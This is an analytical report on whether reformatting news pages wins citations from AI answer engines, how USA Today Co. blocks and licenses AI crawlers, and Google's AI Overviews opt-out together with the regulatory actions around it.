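Two experiments from 2026 come closer to what USA Today Co. describes. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six language models pairs of product reviews that differed in one respect and recorded which review each model cited first. They tested 18 such differences in 252,000 trials, swapping the order of the reviews and replacing the brand names with invented ones.

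Organised sections did no better than dense paragraphs overall. The odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ran from 0.78 to 1.68 across the six models, and some models slightly favoured the dense version. Relevance, position and date had very large effects. A review dated 2026 beat one dated 2019 with odds of at least 14 to 1 in every model, while a recent date had a weaker and less consistent advantage over no date. Newspapers therefore have a reason to keep the publication date when they convert articles, though a 2019 article about a current event would be a poor source regardless of its metadata.

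In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) used more realistic material. They had GPT-5.4 answer 129 everyday questions by searching the web, and saved everything it retrieved. From these records they picked 113 pairs of pages, with both pages in each pair supporting the same fact. They then made two versions of one page in each pair, one in continuous prose and one structured with headings and lists. They put each version back into the saved record and had the model write the answer again.

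The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84), a real gain on an average of about 2.7. But these answers had unusually many citations, with a median of 29 each. A typical consumer product gives far fewer, so a page has less opportunity to be cited repeatedly. It matters more to a publisher whether the model cites the page at all. The structured version was 4.5 percentage points more likely to be cited, but the experiment was too small to establish whether that difference was real (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 10.4).

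The two versions also differed somewhat in wording. To isolate the effect of layout, Selvam and Ghosh put each sentence of the prose version on its own line of a list, without changing a word. The share of answers citing the page rose by 6.7 percentage points across all pairs. But in a subset that they ran twice, it fell by 1.7 points the first time and 8.3 the second, so the effect is too inconsistent to justify redesigning a website.

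In the saved records, 93.2% of the page texts that the search tool returned to GPT-5.4 already had Markdown-style headings, and 76.6% had list markers. The tool had converted the pages itself, so the plan to supply Markdown would not give such a model structure that it otherwise lacked.

Format has clearer effects on token use and accuracy than on citation. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) found that Markdown tables used 8–17% fewer tokens than HTML tables, with similar accuracy. In *PIXELRAG*, raw HTML reduced accuracy by as much as 29.4 points on one set of questions. An AI company might value these benefits, but they do not show that it would cite the publisher more.

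### Comparisons of live pages

Other researchers have studied which pages commercial answer engines cite. The largest published comparisons cover shopping and business software, not news, but they test schema markup and other features that GEO advisers recommend.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about American home internet service over 90 days. They collected 143,249 answers and 396,188 citations, along with a smaller set about specialist business software. Every recommended feature seemed to help when they compared pages across all websites, but the advantages disappeared when they compared each page only with others on the same website.

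| Page feature | Difference in citations, all websites together | Difference within the same website |
|---|---|---|
| Block of questions and answers | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Schema.org markup | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the figures in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Popular websites simply use these features more. Question-and-answer blocks appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter. Headings, lists and tables also made no clear difference within a site.

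How closely a page's text matched the questions did matter. Among pages on the same website, those whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question had 15.5% more citations. A closer match in the title went with 14.1% more. This might help modular stories for reasons unrelated to their code. In the invented bridge story, a module headed "When will the council vote on the bridge?" repeats what a reader might ask. If it gets more citations, the heading's wording may be the reason, and an ordinary article with the same heading might do just as well.

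Chen and Koudas also repeated the questions through OpenAI's API, which lists the pages ChatGPT retrieves. ChatGPT retrieved about 26 pages per question and cited three. All 22,315 pages it cited were on those lists. Among pages of the same website, how often and how high a page appeared on the lists explained 32% of the variation in citations, while all the page features together explained 2.8%. Among pages at the same rank, those with more headings were cited somewhat more, but those with schema markup were not.

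The study was observational, so pages on the same site may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Still, Moore and Dunne (2026) reached a similar result in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, which used about 2 million citations from four engines and 10,000 pages. Among page features, how closely a page matched the questions was again the best predictor of citations, and most of the apparent benefit of the usual checklist disappeared when they compared pages within the same site. On third-party pages, a question-and-answer section was still associated with about 5% more citations. Both researchers work for Discovered Labs, which measures AI visibility for software companies, so they had little commercial reason to play down such features.

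Some earlier research suggests that format does affect citations. *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025) concluded that metadata, clean HTML and structured data lead to more citations, and advised publishers to prioritize them. However, Moore and Dunne point out that this analysis of 1,100 pages did not separate the effect of a page from that of its website. The pages may well have been cited because they were on well-run websites, which also tend to use structured data.

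There is even less evidence on llms.txt and similar files. The search agency SALT.agency refers to research on hundreds of thousands of domains that found no meaningful relationship between having these files and being cited more often.

None of these studies served the same live news stories to bots as HTML and as Markdown and then compared citations.

### Statements from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

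In its guide to generative AI search, announced on 15 May, Google (2026) tells website owners that they do not need to use Markdown, since Search does not use it, or rewrite articles for AI systems. This advice covers Google Search and its AI features, not other companies' products.

John Mueller, who advises website owners on Google's behalf, has called converting pages to Markdown "such a stupid idea". When Lily Ray of the marketing agency Amsive asked him about separate Markdown or JSON pages for bots, he replied that language models had read normal web pages since the beginning, and asked, "Why would they want to see a page that no user sees?" (PPC Land, 2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On Serving Markdown Pages To LLM Crawlers* lists practical doubts, such as whether bots can follow the links in a Markdown file and what happens to a site's navigation.

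His point about links deserves attention because a converter that strips out menus and related stories also removes the links a crawler uses to find other articles. His doubt that bots can recognise Markdown is less persuasive, since Claude Code and some other agents request it.

Fabrice Canel of Microsoft's Bing also answered Ray. He said Bing would crawl both versions anyway to check that they matched, and that pages no user sees are "often neglected, broken". He added, "We like Schema in pages." PPC Land presented the two replies as warnings about breaking search policies, but neither man described a policy violation in the words it quoted.

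In crawler documentation quoted by Search Engine Journal, OpenAI recommends that sites allow its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, to access them to help ensure that they appear in its search results. According to SALT.agency, no major platform has published guidance saying that it prefers Markdown versions of live pages.

These statements fit the research reasonably well, but Google's assurance that ordinary search optimisation is enough looks too simple. Chen and Koudas found that 93% of the pages Gemini cited were missing from Google's top 50 results for the searches Gemini had run, even though Gemini draws on Google Search. They used Gemini's API, so AI Overviews may behave differently, but a good Google ranking is still a poor guide to which pages an answer engine will cite.

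### Reputation, chance and competition

A well-known outlet can gain citations without changing anything. Chen and Koudas asked the model behind ChatGPT, with its search turned off, which websites it would recommend for each question. When ChatGPT later retrieved pages at the same rank, those from websites the model had named had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. USA Today probably has this advantage on national subjects, but many of the group's local papers probably do not. If the company put Markdown on the national site first and compared its citations with those of the local sites, the difference would mostly reflect reputation rather than format.

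Answers also vary when nothing has changed. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, the model reversed 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a page when given exactly the same material a second time. Live engines vary more because they also rewrite their searches. In Chen and Koudas's data, two ChatGPT runs on the same day shared only 15% of their cited pages. A screenshot of one answer is therefore almost worthless as evidence, whether or not it cites USA Today.

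The engines also change over longer periods. ChatGPT's citations shared 40% of the variation between pages of the same website when measured two weeks apart, and 14% when measured ten weeks apart. In another audit that Martinez reviews, only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews overlapped after two months, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. If the company converts its site in January and finds more citations in March, the conversion may not have caused the increase. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* recommends retesting any strategy whenever the model or the service around it changes.

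Finally, changes that help one publisher may hurt another. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested adding references to other sources on all five pages at once. The page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility, while the top page lost 30.3%. That is discouraging for a large publisher that already ranks well. *C-SEO Bench* likewise found that gains shrank as more sites adopted the same methods. If Markdown gives USA Today Co. an advantage, it may last only until other newspapers convert their pages.

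### A test for a newspaper group

USA Today Co. could avoid most of these problems by assigning stories to formats at random. It would first pair stories by publication, subject, length and date, so that one council story from a local paper is matched with another from the same paper. It would then toss a coin to decide which story in each pair gets the new format. Reformatting must not change a story's wording, including its headings. The paired stories should also answer different questions, or they will compete for the same citations.

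Each format needs a separate comparison, because if USA Today Co. changed several at once, it would not know which to keep. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) proposes a randomised test with five groups of pages, including one left unchanged, one with only new headings and one with only added evidence. A newspaper's version might have separate groups for Markdown copies, modular templates and extra metadata.

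Before the coin toss, an editor would write a question for each story that the story answers, phrased three ways and without naming the newspaper. Software would ask each answer engine every version eight times, spread over fixed dates. Martinez suggests seven or eight repetitions as a starting point. The company would then compare the formats by the share of all answers that cite the story, counting answers without links in the total. Where an API lists the pages it retrieved, the company should also save that list to see whether a format affects which pages the engine finds or which of them it cites.

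The number of stories depends on how small an effect the company wants to detect. For a test with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the citation rates for the two formats. Suppose 20% of answers cite a story in the current format and the company wants to detect a rise to 25%. With one answer per story, it needs about 1,090 stories in each group.

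Asking about each story 24 times reduces the number of stories needed, but by less than a factor of 24, because answers about the same story resemble each other. If the correlation between those answers is 0.5, each group needs about 570 stories, and no number of repetitions would bring that below 545. The table shows other cases under the same assumptions.

| Rise in citation rate to detect | Stories per format, one answer each | Stories per format, 24 answers each |
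|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | about 290 | about 150 |
| 20% to 25% | about 1,090 | about 570 |
| 20% to 22% | about 6,500 | about 3,390 |

The middle case requires about 1,140 stories in all, or fewer than six from each of the group's 200-odd local titles, and about 27,000 answers from each engine. A test of that size is practical for a company this large. But the 20% starting rate is a guess, and should be replaced with a rate measured in a small pilot. If only 2% of answers cite a typical story, detecting the same proportional rise, to 2.5%, would take nearly 13,800 stories per format with one answer per story.

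To test formats on news stories, the company would need to ask each engine some questions on the day of publication and others weeks later, because an engine may use a format differently once a story is in its index. It should count copies of a story on sister sites or syndication partners separately, since an engine may cite one of those instead. It should also check its server logs to confirm that each engine's bot fetched the assigned version. A Markdown test would have to exclude engines whose bots the company blocks. For Google, the company would have to test visible templates, because Search doesn't use the Markdown.

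Such a test might still find a benefit that existing studies have missed, especially for tables or for pages that extractors handle badly. For now, the best-supported way to win citations is to publish a page that an engine's search will find and whose text plainly answers the question. Structure may then earn that page a few more links within an answer. Martinez found no technique with a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether engines find a page.

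None of this research measures licence sales, which may not depend on whether a publisher's new format earns it more citations.

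## Blocking AI bots and admitting licensed ones

An AI company has little reason to buy a licence if its bots can collect the same articles for free. USA Today Co. therefore keeps an *allowlist* of approved bots and blocks all others. Digiday reports that The Atlantic, People Inc., Reuters and Time do the same.

### From request to response

Suppose a licensed answer engine's bot requests the invented story about the Mill Street bridge. The request includes a *user agent*, a line of text that names the bot. Before the request reaches the newspaper's server, bot-management software reads that name, usually on the network of a company that delivers the paper's pages. The software checks that the request really comes from the bot's owner, finds the bot on the allowlist and sends the article. An unlisted bot gets an error message, or a price if the paper sells access page by page.

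The identity check is necessary because any program can identify itself by any name. Lane got Time's Markdown pages by using AI bots' names, so Time's servers apparently did not check strictly where his requests came from.

The most common check uses internet addresses. Many bot owners publish the addresses their crawlers use, so a site can refuse a request that gives a crawler's name but comes from an address not on the owner's list. This takes little effort, but the site has to keep its copy of the list up to date. The check also works badly for an AI agent that runs in a user's browser, because the agent shares the user's address.

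A site can use a cryptographic signature to identify a bot regardless of its address. The bot's owner keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The bot uses the secret key to sign parts of each request, such as the site's name and an expiry time, and the site checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, and someone who copied a signature could not use it on another site or after it expired. A scheme called Web Bot Auth applies this method to crawlers and agents.

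Neither check shows whether the bot's owner deserves access. Cloudflare employees Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that the company gives bots a "Verified" label if their operators represent themselves honestly and do not abuse their access. Since July 2026, the label no longer admits a bot by default. The site must also allow the bot's type of activity, such as search.

Even when a newspaper can verify a bot, it may not know who will receive the article, because some platforms run bots for thousands of customers. Lee and Becker propose that each request include the name of the customer and how it will use the text. That would help with honest customers, but a newspaper would still have to trust the platform to name them correctly.

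### robots.txt and enforcement

Websites have used a file called *robots.txt* since the 1990s to tell bots which pages they may fetch. A newspaper with one licensee might publish this:

```text
User-agent: LicensedNewsBot
Allow: /

User-agent: ExampleSearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The last two lines apply to every bot that the file does not name, so the newspaper has to list each search engine it wants to keep. The file only expresses a preference, and a bot can ignore it and fetch the article anyway. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for consent and payment, describes robots.txt as a preference signal that publishers are using as a licensing system. The file also cannot distinguish a commercial training crawler from one that serves an archive or researchers, so publishers often shut out both.

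Newspapers took up robots.txt blocking much faster than other sites. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that about 75% of the 30 large newspaper sites it studied disallowed an OpenAI crawler at some point after mid-2023. Cloudflare reported in July 2025 that only 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains on its network had a robots.txt file, and that 7.8% of those files disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler.

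Some publishers use the file to favour a licensee. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers while disallowing other popular ones, and attributed this to licensing agreements.

Unlike robots.txt rules, blocking bots at the network level doesn't require their cooperation. For *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), researchers tested for this kind of blocking by requesting the home pages of news sites under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. It was less common than robots.txt rules, though on reputable sites the two tended to go together. Because the requests did not come from Anthropic, the test may have counted some sites as blocking Anthropic when they were only refusing impostors.

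The table shows how the two methods deal with different visitors.

| Visitor | robots.txt alone | Enforcement at the network |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed bot | Gets the article | Gets the article if its identity checks out |
| Unlicensed bot that follows robots.txt | Stays away | Refused if it comes |
| Unlicensed bot that ignores robots.txt | Gets the article | Refused |
| Bot using a licensee's name | Gets the article | Refused if the site checks addresses or signatures |
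| Bot posing as a reader | Gets the article | Refused only if the software detects it |

A site's robots.txt file can contradict its network rules, for example by disallowing a crawler that the network lets through. Cloudflare argues that some crawlers ignore the stated preference because of such mismatches (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*). In August 2026 Cloudflare announced a feature that writes robots.txt from a site's network settings, but it works by category of bot and does not read complex custom rules. A publisher that blocks training crawlers in general but has licensed its archive to one company may have to switch the feature off and maintain the file by hand. USA Today Co. would face this problem if it used the feature, because it has separate deals with several AI companies.

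### Cloudflare's new defaults

More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, so its default settings affect many owners who never choose a policy on AI bots. On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare announced new defaults for domains joining its network from 15 September. On pages that display ads, it would block training crawlers. It would also block agents, which fetch pages for a person in real time, as ChatGPT does when a user asks about a link. It would still allow search crawlers, which build an index for later questions. Lee and Becker reasoned that an ad shows the owner wants a person to see the page.

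Cloudflare softened the rule on training before it took effect. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, so under the July plan, any site that blocked training would have shut out all three. In August, Cloudflare changed the default for ad-funded domains to *disallowing* training. It introduced the finished setting on 15 September in *Have it both ways* (2026). The setting blocks crawlers used only for training, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. For the three mixed crawlers, it publishes a no-training preference but still lets them fetch pages for search.

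Once a mixed crawler has fetched a page, the site owner depends on the crawler's operator to respect a training opt-out. Google and Apple do so, according to *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026). Microsoft plans to support the new robots.txt rule from early 2027, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). Owners who want certainty can choose a stricter setting that blocks all three companies' crawlers, but their sites then disappear from those companies' search results.

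These defaults do not change established sites such as USA Today's. They could still help the company sell licences by making free alternatives scarcer, though probably not by much yet. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare sites block AI training and under 1% block search crawlers, so an answer engine that needs today's news can still index nearly all of those sites.

### What the 99% figures measure

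On USA Today Co.'s February 2026 earnings call, Reed said the company blocked more than 99% of verified and unverified AI bots trying to scrape its content without a licence, excluding Google, according to MarketBeat's *USA Today Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. MarketBeat produces these summaries automatically, so the wording may not be exactly Reed's. In August, Chiles said the company blocked about 99% of self-identified AI bots, so the two claims, as reported, cover different bots.

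The February claim includes unverified bots. These may be bots that give a name without proving it, or bots that the blocking software recognises by their behaviour. Commercial tools block both kinds. Cloudflare's documentation page *Block AI Bots* describes settings that cover verified bots and some unverified ones that behave the same way. Chiles's claim covers only bots that identify themselves, which are the easiest to block.

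The remaining 1% may also cover different bots in each account. Reed counted only unlicensed bots, so the 1% had got through without permission. Chiles did not mention that limit, so her 1% could be mostly licensed bots that the company admits. She also did not mention an exception for Google. Its search crawler identifies itself, so her figure depends on whether the company counts it as an AI bot.

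Neither explained whether the percentage refers to bots or to requests, and the difference can be large. For example, a site might know of 300 self-identified AI bots and admit three. In one day, those three might make 40,000 requests and the other 297 might make 160,000. Undeclared scrapers might make another 50,000, half of which the software detects and refuses.

| What the site counts | Calculation | Share blocked |
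|---|---|---|
| Self-identified bots | 297 of 300 | 99% |
| Requests from self-identified bots | 160,000 of 200,000 | 80% |
| Unlicensed requests that it detects | 185,000 of 185,000 | 100% |
| All unlicensed requests | 185,000 of 210,000 | 88% |

The site can truthfully report a blocking rate of 99% or 100% even though scrapers have taken 25,000 pages. It cannot calculate the 25,000 figure because it does not know about the requests it failed to detect. Repeat attempts can also inflate the blocking rate. If a blocked bot tries ten more times, the site records ten more refusals but protects no additional articles.

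Even a perfect count of requests would not show how much content leaks, because one undetected visit can copy a story, and the copy can then go to any number of AI companies. Those companies may also find the text on a syndication partner's site. To estimate leakage, USA Today Co. could ask unlicensed answer engines about details that only its papers have published, and investigate any that appear in the answers. Some would come from other outlets' rewrites, but a long passage in the original wording would suggest a copy of the article.

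### Undeclared scraping and resale

Reed said in August that many crawlers and scrapers want the company's articles without an agreement, according to PPC Land. Measurements of the problem come mostly from companies that sell protection against it, and each measures something different. According to a report cited by Rijo, TollBit, the marketplace that Digiday linked to Time's Markdown pages, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed. TollBit must have recognised those fetchers as AI tools to count them, so the figure is evidence that they ignored sites' preferences, not that they hid their identities. Some AI companies believe robots.txt does not apply when a user has asked for a particular page, which may explain part of the figure.

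DataDome, a bot-protection company, reported in September 2026 that "bad" bot traffic had grown 124% in a year and scraping had grown 185%. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) notes that bad bot traffic grew more than nine times as fast as human traffic, which implies that human traffic grew by less than 14%. These figures are growth rates among visits that DataDome detected, and they don't measure what share of scraping goes unnoticed or what share supplies AI products.

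Crawling by bots that identify themselves has also grown quickly. Digiday reported earlier DataDome figures showing that crawlers for language models rose from 2.6% of verified bot traffic in January 2025 to 10.1% in August. A rise in blocked requests at USA Today Co. could therefore reflect more crawlers that identify themselves, better detection or more persistent scrapers, and each would call for a different response.

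Resale is harder to control because the AI company that uses an article may never visit the newspaper's site. Pachal describes Exa, Parallel and Tavily as data brokers that scrape the web at scale and sell the results to AI companies, advertising agencies, investment firms and other publishers. He cites an estimate that this market is worth about $1 billion, though much of the text may come from sites that permit crawling, so the figure does not measure theft from publishers. It shows that customers will pay for web text in a convenient form, which is encouraging for USA Today Co.'s reformatting. But the company also has to compete with middlemen who may be selling versions of its own stories.

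An allowlist can stop a broker's bot if the software recognises the bot, but it has no effect on copies already in the broker's index. To control those copies, a publisher needs contracts that forbid licensees to pass on its text or buy it elsewhere, or it has to go to court.

### Visibility and scarcity

USA Today Co. wants AI systems to cite it more often, but it blocks nearly all the self-identified bots that could lead to a citation. If an answer engine cannot fetch the bridge story, it will usually cite someone else's account instead.

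The case for blocking AI bots is that an AI company will pay little for articles it can take for free, and a publisher that has never withheld anything cannot credibly threaten to do so. In a 2025 Cloudflare announcement, Condé Nast's chief executive, Roger Lynch, called Cloudflare's blocking tools "a game-changer for publishers" because AI companies could no longer take whatever they wanted for free. The case is strongest for new reporting, which AI companies cannot get from an old copy of the archive.

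A publisher that blocks AI bots may also lose few visits. *terms.txt* cites a study of Google's AI summaries in which people clicked a source in the summary in 1% of visits. If few readers click, an unpaid citation is worth little to a newspaper. Reed told investors in February that the company was not relying on referrals and that licensing was its main way to earn money from AI platforms.

The two policies are compatible if USA Today Co. is mainly trying to win citations from companies that pay it, and from Google, which it does not block. For a licensee such as Microsoft, reformatting could make the articles more valuable when the contract comes up for renewal. Reformatting does not help win citations in products whose bots the company blocks. Chiles did not name the bots on the allowlist, so it is unclear which answer engines the company's GEO work can influence.

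Many AI companies run separate bots for training, for building a search index and for opening pages at a user's request, so a publisher could compromise by blocking the training bots and admitting the others. *Web Crawler Restrictions* found that 9.5% of the sites it studied disallowed CCBot, whose collections many AI companies use in training, but only 6.0% disallowed Perplexity's search crawler. Admitting search bots would preserve citations, but a newspaper would be giving away its current reporting, which is probably what answer engine companies most need to buy.

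Brian Morrissey of the media newsletter The Rebooting doubts that most publishers have much to withhold. In Pachal's account, he argues that AI companies don't pay for most content because it isn't unique. Even the best enchilada recipe has plenty of substitutes. Dozens of outlets report a presidential speech or a football result within minutes, so blocking by USA Today alone hardly affects the supply of such stories. Blocking matters more when one of the group's local papers had the only reporter at a council meeting.

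Even then, exclusivity may not last long. A television station could read the bridge story and publish its own version, which is generally legal because copyright protects a report's wording and not its facts. If the station admits AI bots, an answer engine can give the result of the vote and link to the station. The newspaper paid for the reporting but gets neither credit nor a fee. Readers may be worse off too, because the station might leave out a detail or miss the newspaper's correction of the repair cost. Blocking protects an exclusive story best during its first hours and works better if nearby outlets also block.

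The best evidence on lost traffic comes from Zhao and Berman, who compared newspapers that began disallowing AI crawlers in robots.txt with others that had not yet done so or never did. In the six weeks after a newspaper began blocking, its weekly visits were about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 13%). Two other sources of traffic data, one of which recorded only human readers, gave similar estimates, but neither was statistically significant. The estimated loss remained after about 20 weeks but was no longer statistically significant. Publishers ranked 101st to 500th by traffic showed no loss.

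Zhao and Berman suggest that newspapers that blocked AI crawlers appeared in fewer AI answers, so fewer people thought to visit them. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the timing. Their main analysis covers only the period before May 2024, when AI products sent publishers few readers, and blocking a training crawler does not remove a newspaper from a model that has already been trained. Other changes at the newspapers could have contributed to the drop in visits, although 19 of the 24 that blocked AI crawlers had made no other change to robots.txt around that time.

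The size of the loss and its disappearance may not hold for USA Today Co. in 2026, because the company's blocks are enforced and shut it out of products that far more people now use. If visits fell 7% and digital advertising revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose about $5.6 million a quarter, based on its mid-2026 level. That is just over 25% of second-quarter income from the accounting line that includes AI licensing, though some of that income does not depend on blocking.

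Some publishers' search teams have argued against blocking. At a Digiday event in September 2025, one participant said that visits from AI products were increasing and that a search team had responded, "Please don't block". USA Today Co. could test this advice by admitting one unlicensed answer engine to a random half of its local titles for a few months, then comparing their citations and visits with those of the other half. An open-ended test would give away the articles the company hopes to sell, so it would do better to offer access as a short trial during licence negotiations and restore the block if the AI company declined to buy.

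## Google's crawler and the cost of blocking it

USA Today Co. does not block Google, which uses one crawler, Googlebot, to collect pages for both its search results and its AI answers. A newspaper that blocks Googlebot therefore disappears from Google's search results as well, whereas it can block OpenAI's training crawler without losing any Google visitors. Since the end of August 2026, publishers have also been able to withdraw from Google's AI features while staying in ordinary search results.

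### One crawler, several controls

When Googlebot fetches the invented bridge story, Google adds it to its search index. AI Overviews uses the same index, as does AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. According to Google, both features use its ordinary ranking systems to find pages, then base their answers on what those pages contain, a step called *grounding*. AI Overviews has no separate bot to block, so a publisher has to rely on settings that limit what Google does with a page after fetching it.

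| Control | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Search generative AI control, a setting in Search Console | Links and grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles | Ordinary results; AI training |
| Google-Extended, a line in robots.txt | Training of Gemini models, including those that write Search's AI answers; grounding in the Gemini app | Ordinary results; appearing in AI Overviews and AI Mode |
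| nosnippet tag | Use in AI Overviews, and the text preview in ordinary results | The ordinary link |
| noindex tag | Any appearance in Google Search | Crawling, because Googlebot must fetch the page to read the tag |
| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt | New crawling for Search and Discover | Listings of pages that Google already knows about |

Google says that Google-Extended has no user agent of its own and that the company's existing crawlers do the fetching, so a newspaper that disallows it will see no change in its server logs. The last two rows can conflict. If a site blocks Googlebot and adds noindex tags, Googlebot never reads the tags, so the site should allow Googlebot until the pages have dropped out of the results.

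The first control in the table is new. Until 2026, a publisher that wanted to keep its text out of AI Overviews had to use nosnippet, which also removed its ordinary previews, as Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* explains. Google began testing the new setting in the UK in June. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) quotes Google's notice that the setting had reached all websites worldwide by 31 August.

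On 30 October, Google added a note to its crawler documentation that it intends to support a shared machine-readable signal for training preferences, according to its *Changelog*. The signal could give publishers another way to control AI training and spare them from writing a different rule for each AI company.

### What a publisher loses by opting out

A site that opts out gets no links or visits from Google's AI features. *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, published by Google, reports that more than 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month and more than one billion use AI Mode. Google promises not to use the opt-out setting as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search.

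Opting out does not remove the AI answer from the page. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, content from other sites will still appear and may resemble the excluded site's own. If the local paper withdraws its bridge story, Google can still summarise a television station's version above the paper's link. The paper then still competes with the summary for clicks but is no longer cited in it.

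News publishers that opt out may also lose some placements in Top Stories, the row of news links that Google shows for current events, because that row sometimes appears inside an AI Overview. NewzDash, a company that sells news-visibility tracking, found this in 15.5% of the American trending-news results it tracked that had Top Stories, and in 17.46% of the British ones. Its founder, John Shehata, wrote on LinkedIn that opting out would probably remove a publisher from those rows. Google has not confirmed this, and NewzDash did not publish its sample sizes. USA Today Co. depends on search to bring readers to its breaking news, so it should find out whether Shehata is right before it changes the setting.

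The company could limit the risk by opting out only part of a site. The setting applies to a *property* in Search Console, which can be a whole domain, a subdomain or a directory. Lower levels inherit the choice unless the owner changes it. A local paper could opt out its directory of council coverage, which few rivals can replace, and leave its sports pages in.

USA Today Co. could also measure how many clicks it would lose by opting out. Google's report on AI features shows impressions but, as Search Engine Roundtable notes, no clicks or search terms. The company could instead opt out a random half of its local titles for a month and compare the two halves' total clicks from Google. Google says most content drops out within a few days, so the company could end the test early if traffic collapsed.

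### The UK order and the EU investigation

On 3 June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) legally required Google to offer publishers an opt-out in the UK. Most of the requirement took effect on 3 December, and Google has until March 2027 to let publishers opt out page by page.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers grounding and training, including *fine-tuning*, which means further adjusting a trained model. Google does not have to remove articles already used to train a model. It must not rank a site lower for opting out, in the UK or elsewhere, or get around an opt-out by paying another company to crawl the site. It may still use open-source datasets that contain the same articles. Google must also report clicks and click-through rates from its AI features, which would fill the main gap in its current report.

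The order protects publishers from any country, but only in answers shown to users in the UK. It therefore protects Newsquest, USA Today Co.'s British business, much more than it protects USA Today. In the United States, the company depends on Google's decision to offer the setting worldwide.

Many publishers had asked the CMA to make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, which would have let them block the AI crawler themselves instead of trusting Google to follow a setting. The CMA decided that better controls would achieve its aim at lower cost. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, so duplicating it would have been expensive for Google and, collectively, for the sites it visits.

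Some publishers also told the CMA that AI Overviews are too prominent for publishers to opt out in practice. Competition researchers Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen have argued that an opt-out would be ineffective because it neither protects publishers' businesses nor gives them a meaningful choice. The CMA expects that the right to opt out will strengthen publishers' position in negotiations, but it has left open the possibility of further measures on fair payment. Its expectation is more plausible if many publishers opt out together, because Google can easily replace one newspaper's account of a widely covered event.

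The European Commission is investigating similar complaints. It opened its case in December 2025 over concerns that Google was using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them or letting them refuse, according to Fortune's *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems* (2025). The new setting nominally lets publishers refuse, but it does not provide for payment.

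In July the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use the opt-out, what would persuade them to, and what they thought of Google merging AI Overviews and AI Mode into one product (Pixel Magazine, *Bruxelas quer saber se o “opt-out” de IA da Google é fachada*, 2026). Replies were due on 28 August (Stanciuc, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, 2026), three days before Google finished rolling out the opt-out worldwide, so some publishers were probably judging a setting they had never used.

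The case was still open at the end of October, when five French publishers' groups submitted evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. A fine could reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). A French press association has separately asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for the summaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

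### Evidence on lost clicks

Three much-cited findings about AI Overviews seem to conflict. Two show large losses of clicks, and the third shows big publishers gaining search traffic.

In a Pew Research Center study of Americans' browsing in March 2025, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that did not. They clicked a source cited in the summary 1% of the time, according to 陳 (2026), in *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限*, a report on the Taiwanese technology site iThome. Together, these figures mean people clicked a result or a cited source in at most 9% of searches with a summary, at least 40% less often than in searches without one.

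Pew observed ordinary searches, so the searches with summaries and those without involved different questions. Google shows summaries more often for questions with a short factual answer, such as the date of an election, and some of those searches would have ended without a click anyway. Pew's comparison may therefore exaggerate how much the summaries reduce clicks.

A randomized study avoids this problem because participants are assigned at random to see the summaries or not. The first such study of AI Overviews found that they cut outbound clicks to publishers by 39.8%, according to PPC Land. Of the three, this is the best evidence that AI Overviews cause people to click less. The result is close to the 40% from Pew's figures, but that could be a coincidence, since the two studies did not measure exactly the same thing.

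The third study found that total search traffic to 44 large American publishers had risen 5% since AI Overviews appeared. It compared two periods, so the result also reflects everything else that changed between them, including the news, the number of searches and Google's ranking of each site. Traffic could have risen and still be much lower than it would have been without AI Overviews.

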